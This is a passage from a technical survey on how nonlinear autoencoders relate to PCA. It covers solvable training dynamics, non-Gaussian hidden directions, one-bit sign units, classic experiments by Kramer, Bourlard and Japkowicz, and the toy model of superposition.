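Without biases, pairing units is better than giving each component its own unit, because a single ReLU unit recovers only half the variance of a Gaussian component. In the running example, two units leave an error of 2.75 if each reads one of the top two components, and 1.25 if they are paired on the first.

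### A solvable model of training

Training a nonlinear autoencoder may not reach the best achievable error, since the proof that linear autoencoders have no bad local minima doesn't carry over to nonlinear units. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Refinetti and Goldt (2022) studied whether training reaches it in networks with one nonlinear hidden layer and a linear decoder. Their main results are for networks with the activation g(z) = erf(z/√2), which they call sigmoidal.

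Each input in their model is

x = Ac + √σ·ξ,

where c holds a few random factors, the matrix A spreads each factor over all d input coordinates, and ξ is independent Gaussian noise. For Gaussian factors, the covariance matrix then has a few large eigenvalues, one per factor, and a bulk of small ones from the noise. The large eigenvalues grow in proportion to d. This is necessary because the number of hidden units stays fixed as d grows and the error is an average over coordinates. If the large eigenvalues did not grow, capturing them would make no visible difference to the error. The network sees each example only once.

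The error depends on the input only through 2k numbers, the k pre-activations and the projections of the input onto the k decoder columns. For Gaussian inputs, these numbers are jointly Gaussian, so their variances and covariances determine the error. Refinetti and Goldt derive differential equations for how these variances and covariances change during training. To obtain a closed set of equations, they split each one into contributions from the different eigenvalues of the data covariance. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, three factors and three hidden units, the predicted error closely followed the measured one.

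#### Learning the components in turn

In the encoder equation, the rate of change along an eigenvector is proportional to its eigenvalue, so directions with large variance develop first. The error stays level for a while, drops suddenly and levels off again, as in linear networks that start from small weights. Each plateau in the simulation lies at the PCA error for one, two or three components. The plateaus are distinct only if the eigenvalues are well separated.

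The decoder's weights along the noise directions decay exponentially toward zero, while the encoder's keep their starting values unless weight decay removes them. An encoder row can therefore have a low overlap with every leading eigenvector just because it still contains its random starting weights, so the decoder is safer to compare with the eigenvectors.

#### Alignment, then rescaling

With one hidden unit and 500 inputs, training had two phases. The error fell exponentially until about time 10 in the model's units, then much more slowly, as a power of time. Refinetti and Goldt compared this run with a network whose weights started along the leading eigenvector. The two networks had identical errors during the second phase, so the first phase had aligned the weights with that eigenvector and the second only changed their lengths. The encoder's weights shrank roughly as t^(−1/6), and the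 decoder's grew as t^(1/6).

The formula for the recovered fraction explains this exponent. When s is small, the error above the PCA error is about λs⁴/6, which is proportional to w⁴. The decoder weight that suits a given w is proportional to 1/w, so the excess is also proportional to v⁻⁴. Good networks therefore lie along a valley that slopes gently toward larger v. Since v is much larger than w by then, a step along the valley changes mostly v, and gradient descent moves at a rate equal to the slope in that direction:

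dv/dt ∝ v⁻⁵, which gives v ∝ t^(1/6).

The excess error falls as t^(−2/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 32 times as long.

The paper's formula for the error omits the arcsine. Without it, a suitable decoder would reach the PCA error exactly for any encoder weight, so the valley would be flat and nothing would make the encoder weight shrink. With the arcsine restored, the paper's recommended decoder weight leaves 4.7% of the component's variance unexplained at s² = 1. The encoder weight does shrink in the simulations, which agree with the corrected formula.

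#### Why tied weights fail

A tied network cannot shrink one layer while growing the other. In the simulations, tied sigmoidal networks performed barely better than chance, while untied ones reached the PCA error. Refinetti and Goldt conclude that tying makes learning impossible for sigmoidal units.

That conclusion depends on the scale of the data. By the formulas above, a single tied unit reading one Gaussian component can recover at most 99.8% of the component when its variance is 0.1, 92% when it is 1, and 77% when it is 4. Small inputs keep the unit in its linear regime even when both layers have weights near 1. The eigenvalues in the paper's model are very large, so the best tied unit saturates, but it can still recover 64%. The training, as well as the constraint, must therefore have contributed to the near-chance result.

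Weight decay has a similar but milder effect. It penalizes the large decoder weights that the linear regime requires, so a strong penalty keeps sigmoidal units in the curved part of their activation function.

#### Biases in ReLU networks

ReLU networks came close to the PCA error only if their weights were untied and their hidden biases were trainable. The biases grew large and positive during training, which moved the units into their linear range. Without trainable biases, a network with k units reached roughly the error of PCA with k/2 components. Refinetti and Goldt suggest that this is because only about half of the units have a positive pre-activation at any time. Pairs of units with opposite weights could also produce this result.

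Their networks had no output bias, so the constants that the hidden biases add remain in the output, and the paper attributes a small residual error to them. If all the units are active, these constants can cancel exactly only if the decoder's columns are linearly dependent, in which case k units can represent at most k − 1 components. An output bias would cancel the constants without this loss.

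### Recovering exact components

When a sigmoidal network is in its linear regime, rotating the hidden units hardly changes the output, so individual units need not match individual eigenvectors. Refinetti and Goldt argue that rotating the hidden units of a trained network gives another fixed point of training. Their argument swaps the order of the rotation and the activation function, which is valid only where that function is linear.

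To single out the eigenvectors, one can train both layers on the truncated error from Sanger's rule, with the activations g(zᵢ) in place of the linear outputs. In a test with four hidden units, the data were chosen to have sine waves as eigenvectors so that a match would be easy to see. The first unit's weights were a mixture of waves after ordinary training and the leading wave after truncated training. Both networks reached the PCA error. The truncated updates don't follow the gradient of the squared error, so the error can rise temporarily.

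They also trained networks with 64 hidden units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. With all 64 units, the two methods reconstructed a sweatshirt about equally well. With only the first five, the network trained with truncated updates still produced something close to the original, while the ordinary one mixed in traces of trousers.

### From the model to photographs

Photographs are not Gaussian, so the equations might not describe training on them. Refinetti and Goldt trained sigmoidal networks with two, four and six hidden units on 10,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels each. They solved their equations using only the covariance matrix of those images. The predicted error followed the measured error throughout training.

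In a more direct test, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on the images and the other on Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. The learning curves agreed almost perfectly for linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks with 4, 64 and 128 hidden units. So, of the images' statistics, essentially only the covariance affected the error. This does not by itself show that the two copies had the same weights.

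The theory also rescales the learning rates and the pre-activations so that the limit of large d is well defined. The main results held without this rescaling in networks with five hidden units trained on CIFAR-10. The untied network reached the PCA error for five components as its encoder weights shrank and its decoder weights grew, while the tied network's error stayed above the PCA error for one component.

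### What remains unproved

Refinetti and Goldt derived their equations with heuristic methods from statistical physics. They conjecture that the equations become exact as the number of inputs grows, and leave the proof to later work. They also do not prove that training reaches the principal subspace from a random start. In analyzing the second phase, they assume that the weights already lie along the eigenvectors, and they justify this with simulations. Their evidence for learning in order is also partly empirical. The eigenvalue appears as a factor in the equations and the plateaus appear in the experiments, but no theorem connects the two.

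*Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (Das, Esser and colleagues, 2026) does prove that training follows a set of limiting equations, but for an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder each have a wide nonlinear layer, with a single number passed between them. With N units in each wide layer, the network's error differs from the predicted error by at most about e^(CT²)/√N over a training time T, where C is a constant, so the guarantee weakens quickly as T grows. The PCA limit for one component does not apply to this network, because its last hidden layer is the decoder's wide one.

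## Solved models in which nonlinear units learn what the covariance cannot show

Refinetti and Goldt got almost identical learning curves from photographs and from Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, but this does not hold for all data. In some solvable models, a nonlinear unit learns a direction that cannot be identified from the covariance matrix. With a single hidden unit, learning such a direction requires both a nonlinear activation function and non-Gaussian data.

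### One hidden unit with tied weights

Let the unit have a weight vector w of length 1, shared by both layers, and an activation function σ. With z = w·x, the reconstruction is σ(z)w, and the squared error is

‖x − σ(z)w‖² = ‖x‖² + σ(z)² − 2zσ(z).

The first term doesn't depend on the weights, so training minimizes the average of

Q(z) = σ(z)² − 2zσ(z).

If σ is linear, Q(z) = −z². Its average is the negative of the variance along w, so the best w is the top eigenvector, whatever the distribution of the data.

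If the data are Gaussian with mean zero, z is Gaussian with variance wᵀΣw. The average of Q then depends on w only through that variance, so for a given activation function the covariance alone determines which weights are best. For tanh, the average falls as the variance grows, so the best w is again the top eigenvector. For a quadratic unit, σ(z) = z², the average is three times the squared variance, so the best w is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. For some activation functions, the best variance lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, and every direction with that variance does equally well.

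Higher moments enter only when σ is nonlinear and the data are not Gaussian. The ReLU is the easiest case, because its Q is −max(0, z)², which equals −½z² − ½z|z|. The first term is half the PCA objective. The second term averages to zero if the distribution of z is symmetric, and its average is lowest for directions in which z has a long positive tail.

Take four points in the plane: (2, 1), (−2, 1), and (0, −1) counted twice. They have mean zero, and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 2 and 1, so the eigenvectors are the axes. The coordinates are not independent, though, since the second is positive exactly when the first is not zero. The best weight vectors of length 1 are:

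| Activation | Best w | Error | Overlap with the second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| tanh | (1, 0) | 1.54 | 0 |
| ReLU | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.75 | 0.45 |

The ReLU's weight vector points at (2, 1). The unit reconstructs that point exactly and outputs zero for the others. The mirror-image weight vector, (−0.89, 0.45), gives the same loss. For tanh, Q is an even function, and changing the sign of the second weight leaves the absolute values of the four z's unchanged. The loss therefore has zero slope at the first axis, which here is also its minimum. On Gaussian data with the same variances, the weight vectors of all three units would lie along the first axis.

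A nonlinear autoencoder may still behave like PCA on non-Gaussian data, because much of the data's structure may appear in the covariance. For example, if the data form two equal round clusters centred at μ and −μ, the covariance is a multiple of the identity plus μμᵀ, and its top eigenvector points from one cluster to the other. Cui and Zdeborová (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders*, solved a tied nonlinear autoencoder that removes noise from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. They compare it with a version that lacks a skip connection (a direct path from input to output) and describe that version as closely related to PCA.

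Nonlinear autoencoders can learn the structure of non-Gaussian data. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved that gradient descent on autoencoders with tied weights recovers the parameters of Gaussian mixtures and of sparse-coding models, in which each input combines a few elements of a dictionary. Their proofs assume suitable starting weights, architectures and hyperparameters. Distinguishing this learning from PCA requires data with a direction that the covariance does not reveal.

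### A direction hidden from the covariance

Conde Mendes and colleagues built a model with one visible and one hidden direction, u and v, which are perpendicular unit vectors in d dimensions. Each example is

x = a·u + S(b·v + noise),

where a and b are random numbers with mean zero, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The matrix S shrinks the data along v just enough to bring the variance there back to 1. If a and b are uncorrelated, the covariance is

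Σ = I + E[a²]·uuᵀ.

The top eigenvector is u, with eigenvalue 1 + E[a²]. Every direction orthogonal to u, including v, has variance 1, so PCA cannot distinguish v from noise.

In the main example, a is a standard Gaussian variable, and b is −√2 when |a| is below 0.674 and √2 otherwise. Each value of b occurs half the time. Because b depends on the size of a but not its sign, E[ab] = 0, while E[a²b] is about 1.21. In the plane of u and v, the data are high at both ends and low in the middle, like the four points above.

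The correlation exponent is the smallest power m for which E[aᵐb] is not zero. In the main example it is 2. An exponent of 1 means that a and b are correlated, so the top eigenvector already has a component along v.

To find out how many examples the task needs, Conde Mendes and colleagues analyzed approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that takes the distribution of the data as given. Researchers widely believe it to be among the best efficient methods for such problems. For any finite exponent of 2 or more, it finds both directions once

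n > d/E[a²]²,

which is also where the leading sample eigenvector begins to overlap with u. The hidden direction therefore needs no more data than the visible one. Once the estimate has a small squared overlap p with u, the next step gives it a squared overlap with v proportional to

pᵐ·E[aᵐb]²/m!.

This is positive for any finite m but shrinks quickly as m grows. Correlated a and b lower the threshold. If E[a²] = E[b²] = 1 and E[ab] = 0.5, about 0.81d examples are enough, compared with d when a and b are uncorrelated.

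If a and b are independent, the exponent is infinite, and only the non-Gaussian shape of b distinguishes v from noise. The analysis then suggests that efficient algorithms need a number of examples proportional to d². Independent component analysis is a method for finding such non-Gaussian directions. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, studied FastICA, a standard algorithm for this, and found that with too few examples the overlap after the first step vanishes as d grows. Conde Mendes and colleagues leave open the case where a and b are dependent but the exponent is still infinite, for instance when b is |a| times a random sign.

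### Which activation functions find it

An autoencoder is not given the distribution, and whether it learns v depends on its activation function. The relevant theorem covers gradient flow on unlimited data for an autoencoder with one hidden unit, tied weights, and a weight vector of length 1.

The loss depends on w only through p = w·u and q = w·v. To expand it, one writes Q in Hermite polynomials, which are mutually uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian variable. The second, third and fourth are z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Let c₂, c₃ and c₄ be the averages of Q(z) times each of these. The terms that drive early learning are

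½c₂E[a²]·p² + ½ηc₃E[a²b]·p²q + ⅙ηc₄E[a³b]·p³q,

where η = 1/√(1 + E[b²]).

A random starting vector in d dimensions has overlaps of about 1/√d with both u and v. If c₂ is negative, p grows exponentially and reaches a fixed size in a time proportional to log d. The other two terms then push q away from zero, because their slope in q is a power of p. The unit first turns toward u, which then causes it to turn toward v. If c₂ is zero or positive, p doesn't grow exponentially, and the unit doesn't align with either direction until a time of order √d or later.

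The moment E[a²b] appears with c₃ and E[a³b] with c₄. Odd Hermite polynomials are odd functions and even ones are even, so c₃ depends only on the odd part of Q and c₄ only on the even part. At exponent 2 the unit needs the odd part, and at exponent 3 the even part:

| Activation | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | Finds u | Finds v, exponent 2 | Finds v, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | −2 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
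| z² | 12 | −12 | 24 | no | no | no |
| ReLU | −1 | −0.80 | 0 | yes | yes | can fail |
| tanh | −1.33 | 0 | 0.85 | yes | can fail | yes |
| sigmoid, ELU, Swish, GELU | negative | not zero | not zero | yes | yes | yes |

The last row lists smooth curves whose Q has both an odd and an even part. Some of them are rounded versions of the ReLU. The quadratic unit fails for a different reason. Its c₃ and c₄ are large, but its c₂ is positive, so its weights turn away from the high-variance direction that would have led them to v.

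"Can fail" means that the unit fails for some distributions of a and b. For tanh at exponent 2, one example is Gaussian a with b an even function of a. Then E[aᵐb] is zero for every odd m, and the even part of Q does not push the unit toward v. For the ReLU at exponent 3, the counterexample is b = a³ − 3a. The data are then symmetric about zero, so the odd part of Q averages to zero. Only −½z² remains, so this ReLU unit is exactly equivalent to PCA.

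Other distributions with the same exponent can give a different outcome. With b = (a² − 1) + (a³ − 3a), the exponent is 2 because E[a²b] = 2. But E[a³b] = 6, so by the theorem a tanh unit learns v through its fourth Hermite coefficient.

The table is for weight vectors of length 1. At that length, the activation z + z² − 1 fails because its c₂ is 6, but at length 0.71 its c₂ is −1 and it succeeds. According to Conde Mendes and colleagues, the failures in the table hold at every length, but the successes can disappear if the length is large enough. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, so for the ReLU and ELU its predictions strictly apply to smooth functions with the same first four coefficients.

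The theorem shows only that the overlap with v rises to some level that doesn't shrink as d grows (weak recovery). How far it rises after that depends on every term of the expansion.

### Training on finite data

Gradient flow on unlimited data is an idealization. If stochastic gradient descent uses each example once, training for time T takes roughly Td examples, where d is the number of inputs. By this estimate, the successful activations need about d log d examples, and the quadratic unit needs at least d^1.5. When d is 10,000, ignoring constants, the successful activations need about 92,000 examples and the quadratic unit needs at least a million.

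Conde Mendes and colleagues also trained single-unit networks on fixed data sets with 2,000 inputs, averaging over 30 runs. In the main example, where the exponent is 2, the linear network aligned with u once there was more than about one example per input, but it never aligned with v. A network with the activation tanh(z/4) also never aligned with v. The ReLU, ELU, Swish, sigmoid and GELU networks aligned with both directions, but only with more data than the linear network needed to align with u. At 1.7 examples per input, the ReLU network's overlap with v was still at chance level.

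A second set of runs used an exponent of 3, with b equal to the sign of a when |a| is above 1.18 and to the opposite sign otherwise. The results reversed, matching the predictions in the table. The tanh and sigmoid networks found v, and the linear and ReLU networks did not.

The curves for finite data come from the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics, and describe the global minimum of the training error. They agreed closely with training in the main experiments, but not with plain tanh and few examples. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 6,400 barely reduced that disagreement, probably because this loss has several competing minima.

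### Higher loss, better representation

The nonlinear networks that find v reconstruct both the training and test data worse than the linear network does. This is the PCA limit on networks with a linear decoder. No activation function can give a tied unit a lower error than a linear unit whose weight vector has length 1 and points in the same direction.

To test how useful the learned weights are, Conde Mendes and colleagues labelled each example by the sign of v·x and predicted the label from the sign of w·x. The linear network performed at chance, and the networks that had found v did substantially better. In the four-point example, the label is the sign of the second coordinate. The ReLU's weights give the right sign for three of the four points, while the linear weights do no better than guessing, although their reconstruction error is lower (1.00 against 1.75). The published error rates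 are for averaged inputs. The test averaged the examples with the same label in each batch of 100 and classified the two averages, which removes much of the noise.

The same misalignment appears among nonlinear networks. The ReLU had a higher test loss than the ELU but classified better once there were enough examples. Choosing the activation function by validation loss would then have given the worse representation for this task. Adding a second hidden unit lowered the reconstruction error for every activation tested, but the best overlaps with u and v fell slightly.

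This ranking depends on the label. If the label had been the sign of u·x, the linear network would have ranked first, because with enough data its weight vector is u. A single unit's squared overlaps with u and v cannot add up to more than 1, so a larger overlap with v lowers the maximum possible overlap with u.

The result also depends on tying the weights. An untied tanh unit could approach the PCA error by shrinking its encoder weights until it is nearly linear. Its decoder would then point nearly along u, and the unit would lose v. In this model, the nonlinear unit learns the hidden direction because tying the weights keeps it from reaching the lowest error. The experiments did not include untied networks.

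Cui, Pehlevan and Lu solved a model of a generator built from a two-layer autoencoder and trained on data with a hidden low-dimensional structure. Their solution describes the distribution of the generated samples along a few directions. Comparing this with the distribution of the data gives a measure of performance other than reconstruction error.

### Units that output one bit

Another way to keep a unit from acting linearly is to use an activation function with no linear regime, such as the sign function. Its output is 1 or −1 depending only on the sign of the input, so shrinking the encoder weights does not change it. Each hidden value is a single bit, so the autoencoder compresses d numbers into k bits.

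Shevchenko, Kögler and colleagues (2022) worked out the best such network for Gaussian data in *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods*. They let the number of hidden units k grow in proportion to the number of inputs d, at a ratio r = k/d, whereas Refinetti and Goldt had kept k fixed.

Suppose first that the covariance is the identity. For r up to 1, the lowest error per input is

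1 − 2r/π.

A network reaches the minimum error exactly when its encoder rows are perpendicular and, after the rows are scaled to length 1, its decoder is a multiple of the transposed encoder. Because the data covariance is the identity, every direction is an eigenvector, so any perpendicular set of rows works, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. At r = 1, the minimum error is 0.36. The best possible code with one bit per input would leave an error of 0.25, but a network with a single linear decoding layer cannot reach that.

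The paper also proves that gradient methods find these solutions for r below 1. With tied weights, they do so from any starting weights with independent rows. With untied weights, the proof assumes Gaussian starting weights, many inputs, and an algorithm that rescales the rows at each step and solves for the best decoder.

With unequal eigenvalues, sign units do better if each reads a mixture of eigenvectors. For Gaussian data with the running covariance, diag(4, 1, 0.25), two units that each read one of the first two inputs give an error of 2.07. If they instead read 0.43x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 0.43x₁ − 0.5x₂, and the decoder adapts, the error falls to 1.91. The sum of the two outputs can then be −2, 0 or 2, which describes the first input more finely than one bit can. Each encoder row overlaps the top eigenvector by only 0.65.

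So with several units that cannot become linear, unit alignment can fail even on Gaussian data, although the covariance still determines the best network. For general covariances, Shevchenko and colleagues derive the lowest error of tied networks. The optimal encoder uses the directions with the largest eigenvalues first and may leave out directions whose eigenvalues are too small. Suppose that 100 inputs have 20 eigenvalues of 4, 20 of 2.25, 35 of 1 and 25 of 0.64. A network with 50 units then uses all 40 directions in the first two groups and 10 from the third. Their evidence that untied networks do no better is numerical. Trained untied networks reached the tied bound on Gaussian data and approximately reached it on photographs of cats.

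### From a random rotation to the identity

*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* uses the same sign units to test whether an autoencoder makes use of sparsity in its data. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each is zero with probability 1 − p. Their covariance is the identity, so PCA cannot distinguish the original input axes from any rotation of them, and only higher moments identify those axes.

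The σ² − 2zσ argument gives an exact answer when the encoder rows are perpendicular with length 1 and the tied decoder has the best scale. A sign unit with decoder scale s has an average Q of s² − 2s·E|z|. The best scale is therefore s = E|z|, which reduces the error by (E|z|)². The reductions from different units add up because the rows are perpendicular.

A row that mixes many inputs has a nearly Gaussian z, by the central limit theorem. Then E|z| is √(2/π), about 0.80, and the unit removes 0.64. A row that copies a single input x₁ removes (E|x₁|)². Copying is better than mixing if

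E|x₁| > 0.80.

With the variance fixed at 1, E|x₁| is largest when x₁ is always 1 or −1, and small when x₁ is usually zero and occasionally large. Sparsity therefore makes the input axes worse weight directions for a sign unit.

The paper tests this on inputs whose entries are ±1/√p with probability p and zero otherwise, so E|x₁| = √p. The predicted switch is at p = 2/π, about 0.64. In training runs with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, the encoder ended as a random rotation at p = 0.3 and as the identity matrix, apart from the order and signs of the units, at p = 0.7. The paper calls p the sparsity level, but a larger p means fewer zeros, so the identity appears when the data are dense.

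The argument for the switch compares only two candidates. It is a conjecture, based on simulations, that training always reaches the better one. At p = 0.8, the error first plateaued at 0.36, the value for a random rotation, then dropped to 0.20, the value for the identity. The plateau was longer for p closer to the threshold.

If the non-zero entries are Gaussian, the switch never happens, because E|x₁| = √(2p/π) never exceeds 0.80. For r below 1, the paper proves that with many inputs, the weights follow the same path during training as they would on Gaussian data without zeros. The encoder's singular vectors stay almost unchanged from their random initialization, while its singular values all approach 1. The trained weights therefore reflect the initialization and contain no information about the sparsity.

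Photographs behave the same way. The pixels of whitened CIFAR-10 images approximately follow a Laplace distribution, which has E|x₁| = 0.71 at variance 1, below the threshold. When the experimenters set 70% of the pixels of whitened dog photographs to zero, the trained network's error matched the error predicted for Gaussian data.

A nonlinear output can lower the error without changing the weights. When the encoder is a random rotation, each output of the linear decoder behaves like a multiple of the true input plus Gaussian noise. A function applied to each output can use the fact that most true values are zero, for example by shrinking small outputs further. With the best such function, the error on sparse Gaussian data is below the Gaussian value for every p between 0 and 1, yet the encoder is still a random rotation, so comparing its rows with the input axes would not reveal that the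 network uses the sparsity. For inputs of 0 and ±1/√p, the encoder still switches to the identity, at p of about 0.67.

A decoder with three layers, modelled on a message-passing algorithm, lowered the error further and came close to the lowest error possible for a randomly rotated encoder. An ordinary fully connected deep decoder did no better than the single output function. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of training deep networks, since such a decoder could in principle represent the better solution.

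## Training experiments that compare nonlinear autoencoders with PCA

No network with a linear decoder can have a lower squared error than PCA on the data it is fitted to. This does not settle how close ordinary training comes to the PCA error, or whether a network with a higher error might still be more useful. Bourlard and Kamp concluded in 1988 that nonlinear hidden units do not improve an autoencoder. Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck (2000), in *Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA*, called the equivalence with PCA a common misperception and argued that nonlinear networks can outperform linear methods. The two papers measured success differently, and the outcome also depends on which layers are nonlinear.

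### Speech and handwritten digits

*Autoencoders reloaded* (Bourlard and Kabil, 2022) describes a small test that accompanied the 1988 theorem, alongside newer experiments. The data were 60 vectors of 16 numbers, each summarizing the sound spectrum of a short piece of speech, and the network had five hidden units. Training from the weights given by the SVD could not lower the error any further. Training from random weights always stopped at a higher error, and at different points in different runs.

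Bourlard and Kabil attribute the higher errors to local minima, which nonlinear networks may have. Slow training could also be the cause, since a sigmoidal network that is still shrinking its encoder weights when training ends looks stuck in a local minimum.

The 2022 experiments used two larger data sets. The networks had 50 hidden units for MNIST and 250 for AMI, a collection of recorded meetings in which 351 numbers describe each moment of speech. Bourlard and Kabil trained each network with weight decay from three random seeds, then used a classifier to predict the digit or one of 176 speech sounds from the hidden values.

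| Method | MNIST error | MNIST accuracy | AMI error | AMI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 9.14 | 98% | 0.0015 | 57% |
| Linear hidden units, random start | 9.01 | 98% | 0.005 | 56% |
| Sigmoid hidden units, PCA start | 9.11 | 97% | 0.05 | 55% |
| Sigmoid hidden units, random start | 9.11 | 97% | 0.05 | 55% |
| Classifier on the raw inputs | – | 96% | – | 53% |

On MNIST, all four errors lie within 1.5% of one another, as the theory predicts. The linear network's error is slightly lower than PCA's, which is impossible if both methods are fitted and scored on the same centred images. The scores may come from held-out images, or PCA may have been run on uncentred images. The differences are too small to rank the methods.

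On AMI, the linear network's error is more than three times PCA's, although a linear autoencoder can represent the PCA solution and has no bad local minima. Its training must therefore have stopped before reaching the minimum or minimized a different objective. PCA with 250 of 351 components discards very little variance, so missing a few of the weaker components multiplies the error. A network learns those components last, and weight decay can remove them. The sigmoid networks' error is 33 times PCA's, but part of this excess is unrelated to the activation function, because the linear network's error is also higher than PCA's.

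The PCA start probably helped the sigmoid networks less than its name suggests. Bourlard and Kabil copied the eigenvectors into the decoder and their transpose into the encoder. These weights have the right directions but the wrong lengths, because a sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so without rescaling the network reproduces at most a quarter of each component.

Bourlard and Kabil also tried autoencoders with three hidden layers, but none clearly beat the shallow networks on error and accuracy together. They give no figures for these runs. The deep networks had nonlinear layers in the decoder, so the PCA limit for their bottleneck did not apply. When a network fails to beat PCA, that shows only that one training procedure failed, not that the architecture is incapable of it.

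### Error between the training points

Japkowicz and colleagues judged their networks by how well they extracted features and classified examples, not by average reconstruction error. They were interested in multimodal data, which form several separate groups, and looked at how the reconstruction error varies across the input space, including where there are no training examples. In a linear autoencoder this error has a single valley. With nonlinear hidden units it can have several, which lets the network represent separate groups.

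A small example shows how this fits with the PCA limit. Suppose the data form two clusters in the plane, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each with variance 0.1 in both directions. PCA with one component keeps the first coordinate and has an error of 0.1. A single tanh unit with a large encoder weight on the first input and a decoder column of (2, 0) almost always outputs a value close to 1 or −1, so it reconstructs nearly every point as approximately one of the two centres. Its error is about 0.2, twice PCA's.

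The ranking reverses when the task is to detect whether a new point belongs to the data. PCA perfectly reconstructs every point on the first axis, including (1, 0) and (10, 0), which are far from both clusters. The tanh unit reconstructs both points as (2, 0), with squared errors of 1 and 64. A detector that rejects inputs with high error would therefore work with the tanh unit but not with PCA.

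The two papers mostly answer different questions. With linear output units, the PCA limit applies to the error on the training points, so the error can still have several valleys away from those points. The limit doesn't apply to networks with sigmoidal output units. The papers' real disagreement is over the word "equivalent", which is too strong if it covers everything a network computes. Conde Mendes and colleagues found a similar split in their solvable model, where networks with higher error learned a more useful direction.

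The example doesn't show that training would find the tanh solution. With untied weights and no weight decay, training can lower the unit's error toward 0.1 by shrinking the encoder weight, which merges the two valleys into one. The advantage that Japkowicz and colleagues describe therefore depends on something that keeps the unit out of its linear regime, such as tied weights, a penalty on large weights or limited training time.

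Bourlard and Kabil accept that a network with higher reconstruction error can learn better features. Among their deep networks, those that first expanded the input nonlinearly and then compressed it gave the highest classification accuracy on both data sets. Their shallow sigmoid networks, however, gave no higher accuracy than PCA. This result is weak evidence against Japkowicz and colleagues, because the classifier had its own nonlinear layer of 1,200 units and could separate groups that PCA had left mixed.

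### Nonlinear layers on both sides of the code

A single hidden layer limits what the encoder and decoder can compute. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, worked out that in a more general network the encoder and decoder each need a layer of sigmoid units, because one such layer followed by a linear layer can approximate any continuous function. The complete network has five layers: the input, a mapping layer, the narrow bottleneck, a demapping layer and the output. The compressed code is the output of the bottleneck.

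Researchers compare nonlinear autoencoders with PCA because PCA can need more components than the data have degrees of freedom. *Non-Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (DeMers and Cottrell, 1992) gives the example of a helix. One number fixes a position along the helix, but the covariance matrix of its points has three non-zero eigenvalues, so PCA needs three components.

Kramer tested the five-layer network on two data sets. The first was 100 random points on a circle of radius 0.8. The second came from a simulated chemical reactor, with 100 concentration measurements for each of 25 batches. Only the starting temperature and the amount of an impurity varied between batches, so two numbers should be enough to describe a batch. The table gives total squared errors.

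| Method | Circle, one code value | Reactor, one code value | Reactor, two code values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 27.8 | 145.0 | 25.7 |
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | 26.4 | 144.9 | 25.6 |
| Five layers, four mapping units | 0.35 | 52.1 | 2.26 |
| Five layers, six mapping units | 0.34 | 15.9 | 1.32 |

The network with one hidden layer performs almost the same as PCA, but is slightly better in every column. It can exceed the PCA limit because Kramer used sigmoid units in the output layer as well as the hidden layer. On the circle, its reconstructions lie on a slightly bent line.

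The five-layer network approximately recovered the true parameters. Its code for the circle rose steadily with the angle of the point. Kramer had not given the network the reactor's temperature or impurity values, but its two code values reproduced their layout apart from a rotation.

These errors were measured on the training data. The reactor network with two code values and six mapping units had 1,338 adjustable weights and biases, and the data contained only 2,500 numbers, many of them strongly related. Kramer guarded against overfitting with two statistical criteria that penalize extra parameters, and both favoured the five-layer networks. The recovered layout is stronger evidence than the low error, because a network that had merely memorized 25 batches would not be expected to arrange them by temperature and impurity.

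Kramer also noticed that two bottleneck units trained together sometimes both aligned with the main factor early on. The same happens in linear networks that start from small weights, but the units later separate. In one case, the units in Kramer's nonlinear network stayed aligned. Kramer proposed using a series of networks with one bottleneck unit each and training each on the error left by the previous networks. This resembles the ordering in Sanger's rule.

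Malthouse objected in *Limitations of Nonlinear PCA as performed with Generic Neural Networks* that the encoder is a continuous function, which limits the curves it can describe. On a full circle, for example, any continuous code must give some pair of opposite points the same value, because the difference between the codes of opposite points changes sign over half a turn. The network then reconstructs both points identically. They are 1.6 apart, so at least one reconstruction is off by 0.8 or more.

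Kramer's low error on the circle is possible because 100 points leave gaps, so the code can jump steeply from one end of its range to the other between two neighbouring points. On a complete circle, the points inside that jump would have large errors. Malthouse lists further consequences: the codes are not the best projections onto the fitted curve, which raises the error, and the network cannot model a curve that crosses itself.

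More data would not necessarily settle such cases. According to *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026), statisticians have proved that linear autoencoders and kernel PCA, another nonlinear extension of PCA, converge to the right answer as the sample grows, but such results for nonlinear autoencoders are still limited.

### A nonlinear output layer alone

A nonlinear output layer can make an autoencoder's results differ from PCA even when the hidden units are linear. Kramer mentions an early example in which the network must reproduce M patterns, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Three hidden units are enough for eight patterns, because three bits can number the patterns and each output unit can respond to one combination of bits. PCA with three components leaves an error of 0.5 out of a total variance of 0.875, because the covariance matrix has seven equal eigenvalues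 of 1/8.

The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to sparse data. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the toy model a feature is simply one input coordinate. The hidden layer is linear, the weights are tied, and the output passes through a ReLU:

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the standard version, in which most inputs are zero and the active ones are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. No input is negative, so replacing a negative output with zero always brings it closer to the target. The best network of this kind therefore never has a higher error than PCA, but whether its error is lower depends on the data.

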